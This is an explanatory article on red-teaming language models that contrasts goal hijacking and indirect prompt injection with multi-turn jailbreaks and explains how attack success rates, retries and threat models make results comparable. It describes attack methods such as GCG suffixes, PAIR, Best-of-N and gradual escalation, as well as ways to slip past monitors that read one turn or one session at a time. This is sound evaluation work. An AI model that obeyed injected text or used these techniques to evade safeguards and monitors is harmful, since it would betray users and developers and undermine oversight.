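# Goal hijacking and multi-turn attacks in red-teaming language models: what each tests and how to compare the results

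## How red-teaming moved from single prompts to conversations

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find its failures before others do. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming method, uses the term for any adversarial probing of an AI system, whether testers want an overall picture of its risks or a way to trigger a specific failure.

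An attack on a language model is usually text. It may be a single message, a long conversation, or a sentence planted in a web page that the model will read while doing a task for a user. Results for all of these are reported as similar-looking percentages that measure different things. The reasons start with what a model receives as input.

### What the model receives

A large language model is a program that continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a popular software library for running models, describes how a chat becomes such a sequence. The software stores the chat as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for directives on how the model should act, "user" for the person's messages, and "assistant" for the model's replies. It then converts the list into one sequence of tokens, usually with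 special markers that show where each message begins and which role it has, and the model continues that sequence.

The model's earlier replies are part of that run of text. By the fifth message of a conversation, the input contains the first four messages and the four answers to them, so an attacker who can steer the early answers can influence the later input. When an application looks up a document or runs a web search, the result is added to the same sequence. A developer wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions that set the model's task), a user typed the question, and an adversary may have written the web page, but the model receives all of it as text in one sequence. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this as the structural cause of attacks that hide instructions in a model's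 input.

The markers label each source, but the model has to learn from training to rank one source above another. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues compared a model without such a ranking to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues set out OpenAI's current order in *IH-Challenge* (2026): system, developer, user, tool. (Developer messages came later, and many papers still call the application developer's text the system prompt.) Formally, the rule starts with the set of all possible responses, *B*₀, and goes down the ranks. At rank *i*, it keeps only the responses that also satisfy that rank's instructions *C*ᵢ, so *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ. If that would leave no responses, the rule ignores the conflicting instructions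 and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the rule ignores the user's instruction and the model should refuse.

Training also has to teach the model which requests to refuse no matter who makes them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. It also acknowledges that OpenAI's released models do not fully behave as specified. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in a new situation. Red-teamers look for cases where the model's behavior departs from its specification.

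### The terms

Goal hijacking makes a model pursue the attacker's task in place of the one its developer or user assigned. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) formalizes this as a system prompt *S* that gives the model a goal *G* and an attacker's input *P* that makes it carry out a different goal *G*′. For example, a grammar corrector's system prompt tells the model to correct whatever sentence the user submits, so "She are a student" should come back as "She is a student". The attacker instead submits an instruction to drop the task and print a certain line about the weather. If the model prints that line, the hijack has worked. The output is harmless, but it still counts as a failure because the attacker chose the task.

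Goal hijacking is usually done through prompt injection, the placing of instructions in text the model processes. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it sits in content the model reads. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team, gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden text that directs the assistant to output a malicious link. The user typed nothing hostile and is the victim.

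A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The grammar corrector received no such request. In a jailbreak, the request itself is the problem, and the model may have no assigned task to displace.

Papers define goal hijacking, prompt injection and jailbreaking in overlapping ways. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), a survey, gives "goal hijacking" as another name for prompt injection. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), which came out of a public prompt-hacking competition, defines jailbreaking as getting a model to do or say unintended things through prompting, which is broad enough to include the weather line. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats injection, system prompt theft and jailbreaks as failures of one instruction hierarchy whenever they produce behaviour that conflicts with higher-priority instructions.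 That is a sensible view of the mechanism, but it does not make the success rates interchangeable. It is safer to check what each paper counted as a success than to rely on the label.

The target is the model or system under attack, including its system prompt, settings and any filters. A turn is one attacker message and the target's reply. A multi-turn attack spreads over several turns, so the target's input includes the earlier messages and its own replies to them. The attacker wants a text that the target would refuse to write if asked outright. The attacker starts with a general, harmless question about the subject, then picks a point from the reply and asks for more on it. Another message might ask the target to recast its own words in a different form. No single message has to show the whole aim, and by the end, a request that the target would have refused in isolation looks like a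 small extension of what it has already written.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), describe an attack within a single conversation as a loop. At turn *t* the attacker sends a query *q*ₜ. The target produces a response *r*ₜ that depends on the query and the history, *H*ₜ₋₁, and the pair is added to the history: *H*ₜ = *H*ₜ₋₁ ∪ {(*q*ₜ, *r*ₜ)}. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, scores the output against the attack goal. The attack succeeds at the first turn where the score reaches a set threshold and fails if no score reaches it within *N* turns. A single-prompt test is the same loop with *N* = 1.

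The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successful. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), gives the classical formula as ASR = Σᵢ *I*(*Q*ᵢ) / |*D*|, where *D* is the set of test queries and *I*(*Q*ᵢ) is 1 if the model's output complies with query *Q*ᵢ and 0 otherwise. The difficult part is deciding whether an output complies. According to the survey, some researchers look for stock phrases such as an apology and others ask a language model, so two papers can use the same formula with different definitions of success.

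### From 2022 to 2026

Most red-teaming effort moved roughly from handmade prompts to automated ones and then to conversations, but the methods did not first appear in that order.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (February 2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, automated red-teaming because hand-written test cases were expensive and therefore few. They had one language model write the questions and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flag offensive answers. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Later that year Anthropic published 38,961 attacks that people had made in conversation, most of them between one and four turns long. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected these for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* by recruiting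 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended chats with an AI assistant.

Both groups were looking for harmful content from a general chatbot. By then companies were also building customer-facing products on OpenAI's GPT-3, and few researchers had studied what a hostile user could do to such a product. In November 2022, Perez (a different Perez) and Ribeiro used simple handcrafted messages to divert GPT-3 from its assigned task, an attack they called goal hijacking in *Ignore Previous Prompt*.

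ChatGPT appeared that same month, and in 2023 attention shifted to the refusals of public chatbots. The first jailbreaks were improvised by hand. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) traces the move from these to attacks generated by algorithms. Some methods compute a hostile string from the model's internals, which normally requires full access to the model, while others need only its replies. *AMT-X* (2026) describes PAIR and TAP as repeatedly refining one prompt with feedback from a judge, with TAP using a tree-shaped search. In this attacker-side iteration, the attacker learns from each failure but sends every new version in a fresh conversation, so the target never sees the earlier tries. Lin and colleagues' monthly count of red-teaming papers rose from two in January 2023 to 57 in February 2024.

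Applications also changed in 2023. Microsoft released Bing Chat that February, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a shift towards products that connect a model to tools, databases and outside sources. Each connection is a route for indirect injection, so testers had to test those connections too.

Testers returned to conversations in 2024 for two reasons. The first was that people use chat models in conversation, where an attacker can adapt to a refusal and build on an answer; Li and colleagues argue that most earlier work had treated the individual prompt as the unit of attack and ignored the interaction. The second was a study in which Nathaniel Li and colleagues had human testers spend several turns attacking defences that had reported single-digit ASRs under automated single-turn attacks. According to *AMT-X*, the humans' ASR passed 70%. That comparison changes the attacker as well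 as the format, so the gap cannot be attributed to the extra turns alone. The gap was still large enough to make single-prompt results look like poor evidence of safety. Automated multi-turn attackers were also arriving. *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes two of them: Crescendo, which gradually steers a harmless conversation, and the later X-Teaming, which splits the planning and the attack among several cooperating models.

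In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to train such attackers by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when they work. DeepMind's group had tried this for test questions in 2022. Conversations are harder because the attack may succeed only at the end, and the training has to determine which earlier messages contributed to that success. *MJ* (2026) is about this problem, called credit assignment. TROJail, which *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) cites as earlier work, optimises over the whole conversation and rewards intermediate steps.

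Tests of agents, which are models that act through tools, developed over the same period. They were motivated by the greater harm a hijacked agent can do, such as sending away someone's files, when a hijacked grammar corrector would only print a silly line. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes agent hijacking through retrieved documents and tool outputs. Hostile text can also come from inside the system. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) opens with an incident in which some agents mistook messages from other agents for authorisation to override higher-priority instructions.

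The older tests are still useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as, and sometimes better than, gradient-based ones, which compute an attack from the model's internals. In 2026, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI ran several generations of tests on the same model, GPT-5-Mini. Before their extra training, it kept to its higher-priority instructions in 99% of cases on one version of a password-guarding game, but in 63.8% against human red-teamers who adapted their attacks. The training raised the second figure to 88.2%. The password game could hardly have shown that improvement because the model's score was already near the maximum, but it is still an easy way to notice if a later model gets worse.

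### From finding failures to counting them

Red-teaming began as a search for new kinds of failure. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) mention that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found the model would sometimes unintentionally imitate the user's own voice. A benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) would probably have missed this, since somebody has to think of a failure before writing an item for it. The problem was also worth fixing whether or not anyone had measured how often it happened. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly write that benchmarks make models easy to compare on a common dataset but measure existing notions of harm, while red-teaming takes far more human effort and can reveal new ones.

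The two feed each other. Ahmad and colleagues describe human testers writing a first set of prompts, which automated generation then enlarges into an evaluation that developers can repeat on each new version of a model. The demand for such numbers is understandable. A developer wants to know whether this month's model is safer than last month's, and a buyer may want to compare two vendors. By October 2026 the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* from OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) project

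 (OWASP is a software-security organisation) was asking for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes across models, applications and agents.

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues red-teamed language models both to find examples of harm and to compare three model sizes and four model types. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed a flat trend. At every turn, attackers saw two candidate replies and were asked to choose the more harmful one, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad reply. They rated their own success from 0 to 4, and about 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. None of this is a defect when the goal is to find harmful examples, and the second reply helps. But each of these features can affect a measured success rate, so another laboratory with a different set-up could get a different figure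 from the same model.

The success rate can depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a tester tries forty phrasings of one request and only the last one works. The developer should hear about that failure, but the success rate is 2.5% if each phrasing counts as an attempt and 100% if the whole request counts as one.

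## Deciding what the test should show

A tester has to decide both what the attacker wants and how the attack reaches the target, and can combine these choices freely. Goal hijacking is something an attacker may want, and using multiple turns is a way to deliver the attack. The two can look like alternatives because lists of attack types often put them side by side.

The definitions allow this. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* defines hijacking without specifying a number of messages. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, sort prompt injections by how their text is built and set aside three other properties: the attacker's goal, the method that found the text, and the delivery, which includes the turn structure. Gan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Risks*, surveyed threats to agents and found work on multi-round interaction for both goal hijacking and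 jailbreaking. An attacker can also keep the goal and change the delivery. For example, *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* mentions a method, M2S, that rewrites a whole multi-turn jailbreak as one prompt.

### Objective and delivery

Crossing the two choices gives four kinds of test.

| | One prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Divert the task** | A user of a grammar corrector submits an instruction to print a line about the weather. | A homework tutor's system prompt allows hints only. A student asks for a hint, then for a check of each line of working, and finally gets the tutor to write out the answer. |
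| **Obtain refused content** | One message makes a request that the model should refuse, wrapped in a fictional setting. | The first message asks a general question. Later messages ask for more on parts of the replies, until the target has written what it should have refused. |

Diverting a task over several turns is probably the least familiar of these. OpenAI (2025) ran such a test in a joint exercise with Anthropic, in which each company ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models. Each dialogue began with an instruction in the system message, and the user's messages coaxed the model to break it. Human red-teamers had found these messages by working against particular models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word to the others. A replay is easy to repeat but probably weaker than a live attack, because the later messages respond to a different model's replies.

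*ChatInject* (2025), which tests third-party injection, reports that human-made multi-turn datasets existed for jailbreaks but not for prompt injection, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the goals of a jailbreak dataset for comparison. Their own attack plants a ready-made dialogue in material that an agent reads. The number of turns in that dialogue made little difference to the success rate. This result is not evidence about real conversations, because the dialogue arrives all at once and the target wrote none of the replies.

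The two objectives can overlap. An attacker may hijack a task to get content the model would normally refuse, as in the TaskTracker dataset, where harmful requests appear inside the data a model is processing. If the model does not comply, testers cannot tell from the outcome alone whether it ignored the instruction because of its source or refused because of its content. A hijacking test is easier to interpret if the injected task is one the model would do for someone authorized to ask.

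A dataset's items are also worth reading before you trust its label. Damianakis and Psounis included Agent-SafetyBench in their collection of injections and then found that 20 of its 24 templates were jailbreaks aimed at safety training.

### What each family tests

Hijacking tests whether a model keeps following the instructions of the party entitled to give them, even when the injected task is harmless. Perez and Ribeiro got one GPT-3 model to print a harmless string 70.0% of the time, but two hostile sentences only 58.6% and 49.3% of the time. The user had the same authority in all three cases. The lower rates are plausibly due to some tendency to avoid hostile text, in which case they reflect both that tendency and the model's resistance to hijacking. A developer who tested only the most hostile sentence would have underestimated how easily a user could take over the application.

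Multi-turn jailbreaks test whether a model still refuses when the attacker spreads a harmful request over a conversation. A single-prompt jailbreak has to contain the whole request, even if disguised, whereas in a conversation the request can emerge gradually. *MT-JailBench* notes that the replies along the way need not be harmful. To resist, the model has to recognise where the conversation is heading and decline a request that may look fine on its own.

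If the target includes safety software around the model, a multi-turn test also tests that software. Li and colleagues distinguish the judge, which scores the attack for the experimenter, from the monitor, which is the safety mechanism in the deployed product. A monitor may inspect only the current turn, the full history of a session, or several linked sessions. A monitor that inspects one turn at a time could do very well on single prompts and still miss an attack that escalates slowly over many turns.

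### Why passing one test says little about the other

A model needs to put its system prompt above other instructions in its input, and it also needs to refuse harmful requests. A test of one ability can miss a weakness in the other, as two hypothetical models more extreme than any real one show. The first follows its system prompt exactly but has had no training in refusal. It would ignore the weather instruction every time, but it would also write anything a user asked for unless the system prompt forbade it. The second refuses every harmful request, however slowly the attacker builds up to it, but treats all instructions in its input as equally binding. No jailbreak would work on it, but anyone who could get text into its input could make it print the weather line.

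Jailbreak tests measure refusal, but there is some evidence that refusal does little to protect agents from indirect injection. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, reports that they compromised 19.6% of runs on average, according to a language-model judge. No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of cases, so most of the runs that escaped compromise did so for some other reason. In some, the model presumably ignored the injected text and carried on with its task. Others may have ended too early for the attack to succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was compromised in only 3.2% of runs, but a cost cap had cut its runs short.

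More capable models are not reliably harder to compromise either. In the same benchmark, GPT-5 had a compromise rate of 26.3%, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

The ranking of models can also change with the test. In OpenAI's exercise, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the best at keeping to the system message when a user contradicted it, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 and further ahead of its other models. But they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Some of this reversal may come from how OpenAI built the tests. Its red-teamers had developed the system-message dialogues against OpenAI's own models, which probably favoured Claude. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader.

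Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was the company's most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. But it responded badly to harmful requests made in a single message a little more often than other recent Claude models did, and it performed about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn testing. Someone who had seen only the injection result would have expected a safer model overall.

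Still, the abilities are partly related. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product, improved the handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn conversations. A model that follows its system prompt more reliably should benefit more from such instructions. One failure can also cause another. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that an injection that hijacks an agent may lead it to use its tools unsafely.

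Testers have to measure how far an improvement carries over, even from one kind of hijacking test to another. After Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini extra training, OpenAI reported that its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user messages, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user messages. On conflicts between system and developer messages, it stayed at 0.86.

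### Who attacks and who is harmed

In the grammar-corrector example, the user is the attacker and the developer is the victim. Damianakis and Psounis give more realistic cases, such as a user who extracts a confidential system prompt or makes a support bot recommend a competitor. These attacks may embarrass the developer or cost it money, but they don't target the user.

With indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who wrote an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim. In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026), and it may not be obvious who the victim is. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) contrasts jailbreaks on this point with an attack in which a third party plants security flaws in the code that a model writes for its user. That attack clearly harms the user and may give the attacker access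 to the user's data.

The attacker's position affects what the model should do. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several vendors' documents as authority tiers, in which a user's message has medium authority and a web page, a tool's output or an uploaded file has none. Vendors differ on some details, and the tiers are not a standard. Users may legitimately change a great deal, including the topic, tone and language, so the model has to work out which changes the developer would allow. A web page is simpler to handle because the model should ignore any instructions in it and use only the information.

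The simpler rule is not necessarily easier to follow. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded in about 0.05% of its direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate in OpenAI's tests of indirect injection was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. The tests may differ in more than the attacker's position, so the ratio is only a rough comparison. But a team whose product reads email would learn very little from the direct-attack rate.

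### Retries that the target never sees

The term "multi-turn" is also ambiguous in another way. PAIR, which repeatedly refines one prompt, succeeds in about twenty queries. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) lists it with Crescendo as a multi-turn attack and treats each refinement as a step in an adversarial conversation. That is a fair description from the attacker's side, but the target receives each of the roughly twenty prompts as the start of a new conversation.

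Suppose an attacker spends twelve queries on one goal. If the attacker rewords the request in twelve new chats, each input to the target contains only one message from the attacker. If the attacker holds a single conversation, the final input contains all twelve. The attacker could also try three versions of each message and keep only the best, which would leave a conversation of four turns. These attacks would look the same in a report that gives only the number of queries. But the rewordings do not test resistance over a conversation, and when the attacker discards drafts, some of the success may come from being able to choose between replies.

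*MT-JailBench* records these choices. After each reply, its flow controller can advance to the next turn, retry the current turn with a revised message, restart from the beginning or an earlier turn, or stop. Only an advance makes the conversation longer, so a five-turn transcript may come from a much longer search, and a reader would need the full log to see it.

Li and colleagues draw a related distinction between dialogue escalation, which shapes the conversation, and strategy refinement, which revises the attacker's plan while the objective stays fixed. One attack can do both. They also describe attacks that divide an objective among isolated sessions and combine the outputs elsewhere. A monitor that reads every full conversation could still miss these, because no conversation contains the whole objective. Rewording a request in a fresh chat poses a similar problem for defences that rely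 on conversation history, because a new chat has none, although a system that links requests from the same account might detect the repetition.

### Writing the threat model down

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, offer a compact way to record what a test is about. Their probabilistic threat model has three parts, *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*):

- *s* is the success criterion. It takes a response *R* to a base prompt *P* and returns 1 if the response counts as undesirable behaviour and 0 if it does not.
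- *D* is the distribution of goals, meaning the population of harmful requests from which *P* comes.
- *C* is the set of conditions, including the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

With one response per goal, the test should estimate the attack success probability, α = Pr[*s*(*R*; *P*) = 1], where *P* comes from *D* and the attack follows *C*. The reported ASR is an estimate of α that uses a finite list of prompts in place of *D* and an imperfect judge in place of *s*. The threat model also needs a rule for combining several tries at a goal into one verdict, because an ASR normally counts goals and repeated sampling can raise it with no change in the attack.

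Writing down *s* does not guarantee that it is sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a precise criterion that has nothing to do with safety, one that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable.

The definition was written for jailbreaks, but it also works for hijacking if each goal pairs an application and its assigned task with the output the attacker wants instead. The table below applies the definition to Perez and Ribeiro's hijacking test and to the multi-turn test in *MT-JailBench*, using the stricter of that benchmark's two budgets.

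| | Hijacking test (2022) | Multi-turn test (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ***s*: success** | The model prints the attacker's chosen string instead of doing its task. | The target produces the harmful behaviour that the attacker wanted. Three judges must agree. |
| ***D*: goals** | 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, each paired with a string to print. | 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public test collection. |
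| ***C*: conditions** | A user enters one handcrafted message in the application's input field. | The attacker reads the replies but cannot see the system prompt or the model's internals. The limits are ten interactions in total and three retries per turn, with no restarts. |

All three parts differ, but the resulting numbers can be similar. Perez and Ribeiro report 58.6% for one of the hostile sentences, and *MT-JailBench* reports 59.1% for X-Teaming against Meta's Llama-3-70B. This similarity doesn't mean that the two models are about equally safe, or that hijacking and multi-turn attacks are about equally effective.

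This comparison lacks conceptual coherence. Chouldechova and colleagues use the term to mean that the underlying probabilities can be meaningfully compared for the claim being made. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise without making the comparison fairer. They also require measurement validity, which means that the ASRs are sound measurements of those probabilities.

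A comparison can be coherent even if the two tests differ. Chouldechova and colleagues consider comparing risk areas, such as crime and adult content. If dataset developers made up a list of requests for each area, one list might be much harder than the other, and a difference in ASR could reflect the lists more than the model. If both lists instead represent the harmful requests that people send to a deployed system, the difference shows where that system misbehaves more often in ordinary use, though not that it is more vulnerable there in an absolute sense.

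A tester can work backwards from the claim the test is meant to support. If a team wants to claim that strangers cannot use email to make its assistant forward a user's files, it should count an attack as successful when the assistant sends a file it should not have sent. The attacker's goals should involve files and tasks like those of real users, and the attacker should be able to write emails but not the user's messages. The team may not need a multi-turn test for this claim. If the claim is that a chatbot keeps refusing over a long conversation, the team needs requests that the chatbot refuses when a user asks outright, an attacker who can respond to each reply, and a stated limit on both visible turns and hidden retries.

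## Setting a single-prompt baseline

To find requests that a chatbot refuses, a tester may need to send each one more than once. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so it can refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. If an attacker disguises a request in ten different ways and one of them works, sending the plain request ten times might have worked too.

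A tester needs two attack success rates (ASRs) for the plain requests. The one-shot ASR is the share of goals achieved when each goal gets a single sampled response. The best-of-*K* ASR is the share achieved in at least one of *K* tries, where *K* should equal the number of tries the attack will get.

A single-prompt baseline can be well above zero. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to three small open models with no attack. According to a language-model judge, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B complied with none of them, but Vicuna 7B complied with 24%. An attack that put twenty examples of harmful questions and answers before each request scored 44% on Vicuna. The attack therefore seems to have added 20 percentage points, less than half of what the 44% alone would suggest.

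### The main single-prompt attacks

The oldest attacks are prompts that people wrote by hand and shared online. Most set up a role or a fictional situation and leave a slot for the request, so the same template can be reused for any goal. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested ten popular templates on 100 harmful behaviours. On average, the templates worked 56% of the time on Vicuna 13B, 20% on GPT-3.5 and 3% on GPT-4. They never worked on Llama 2 or the two Claude models tested.

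Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses an optimiser instead of a human writer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the request as it was and added a suffix of 20 tokens. They wanted the model to begin its reply with a phrase that agrees to the request, because a model that has started by agreeing will probably carry on. If *x* is the request plus the suffix and *y*\* is the agreeable opening, GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

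*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y*\* | *x*).

At each step, GCG shortlists 256 replacements for each position in the suffix, using the model's gradients to estimate how changing a token would affect the loss *L*. It then tests 512 random single-token swaps from the shortlists and keeps the one with the lowest *L*. The original experiments ran for 500 steps. An attacker can run GCG only on an open model, but a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another.

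Published success rates for GCG vary widely. Zou and colleagues reported 56% on Llama 2 7B with a separate suffix for each request. Chao and colleagues got 2% on the same model, with different requests and a judge they had chosen to keep false positives low. Nguyen and colleagues got 18% with half as many steps. A tester who wants to compare a new attack with GCG therefore has to rerun GCG rather than take a figure from an earlier paper.

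In PAIR, an attacker language model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the prompt fails, the attacker uses the prompt, reply and score to write a new version for a fresh conversation. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these streams per goal with up to three prompts each, or at most 90 queries, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals with Vicuna 13B, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that PAIR's best single configuration failed on requests where other configurations could succeed, so one failed PAIR run is weak evidence that a request is safe.

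In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request and sent new versions until one worked or they had sent 10,000. This method, Best-of-N, uses neither an optimiser nor an attacker model. (Best-of-*K*, despite the similar name, is a scoring rule that can apply to any attack.) Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet each unaltered request once, 0.6% succeeded.

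The jump from 0.6% to 78% combines the effect of the random changes with the effect of 10,000 tries. To separate them, Hughes and colleagues also sent unchanged requests 500 times. With 500 tries each, the altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often, depending on the model. The changes clearly help, but by much less than the 130-fold difference between 0.6% and 78%. The successes also involved a good deal of luck, since text prompts that had worked once produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time when the researchers resent them.

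These results are now mostly history, since developers have replaced the commercial models involved. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried random text changes on the newer GPT-4.1-mini. With 1,000 tries per request they reached 89% or 93%, depending on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues reran GCG and PAIR on small budgets, 250 steps for GCG and at most nine prompts for PAIR, and got these success rates:

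| | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain request, asked once** | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| **GCG** | 18% | 34% | 28% |
| **PAIR** | 8% | 34% | 20% |

On Vicuna, each attack gained ten percentage points over the plain request, or five requests out of 50. The same model judged PAIR's prompts during the search and scored the final results, which may have favoured PAIR. All three targets are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the table is weak evidence of how safe those models are.

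### How retries raise a success rate

Suppose that each try at a goal succeeds with probability *p* and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

If *p* is 0.01, a single try succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success rises to about 60% with 90 tries and to 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, with 392 tries, even though each try still has a 1% chance of success.

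The formula does not describe every attack. PAIR's tries are not independent, because each prompt builds on earlier failures. A model at temperature 0 always takes the most probable token, so sending it the same prompt 392 times would produce almost the same reply each time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a best-of-*N* figure is meaningful only if something in the prompt or the target varies between tries.

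Best-of-*K* also measures success for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers the stricter rule that every try must succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. An attack that works 90% of the time on every goal would score almost 100% under best-of-ten, but 35% if all ten tries had to succeed.

A test set's one-shot ASR is an average over its goals, so using it as *p* overestimates the success rate after repeated tries whenever the goals differ in difficulty. Extra tries add nothing on goals that have already succeeded or never will. For example, take two test sets that both have a one-shot ASR of 3.5%. In the first, every goal has *p* = 0.035, and ten tries achieve about 30% of the goals. In the second, half the goals have *p* = 0.07 and the other half can never succeed, so ten tries achieve about 52% of the achievable half, or about 26%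 overall. After 100 tries, the success rate is about 97% in the first set and 50% in the second.

Estimating *p* separately for each goal can lead to the opposite error, a prediction that is too low. A goal that fails on all of its first 100 tries gets an estimate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will also fail on the next 900. But if its true rate is one in 500, it has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. Feng and colleagues made predictions this way from 100 tries per goal and compared them with the measured ASR at 1,000 tries. The predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, and every error was an underestimate.

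Their own method, SABER, assumes that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It fits the curve to the results of *n* tries per goal and extrapolates to *N* tries:

ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

The fitted α sets how quickly the remaining failures disappear as the attacker keeps trying. This method cut the average error to 1.7 points, but it may not work as well elsewhere, since researchers disagree about the shape of these curves. The Beta assumption implies that failures decline as a power law when *N* is large, and Hughes and colleagues had also fitted a power law to their results. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law and models the differences between prompts with a log-normal distribution instead. When a tester is able to run the extra tries, doing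 so is better than extrapolating.

Retries can change which attack looks best. Feng and colleagues tested random text changes and ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, against GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM did better on the first try, but the random changes were ahead by the fifteenth.

### Best of 392 against one response

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack had hundreds of attempts and the other had one. The attack with hundreds was Generation Exploitation, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It keeps the request the same and varies the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. Raising the temperature setting, for example, makes the model more likely to pick improbable tokens. Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses from each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model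 chose the most promising response, and a separate classifier judged whether it was a success.

On Llama 2 13B-Chat, Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. But for GCG, Huang and colleagues sampled only one response per request, using the suffix from the last of 500 steps. A request that works once in a hundred tries would have a 98% chance of counting as a success with Generation Exploitation's 392 tries, but a 1% chance with GCG's single try. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these scores. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the suffixes GCG produces along the way and counting a request as a success if any of them works.

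They also checked whether the decoding settings made the model more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had claimed. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting and added two higher temperatures. On the 13B chat model, the one-shot ASR stayed around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose steadily with temperature.

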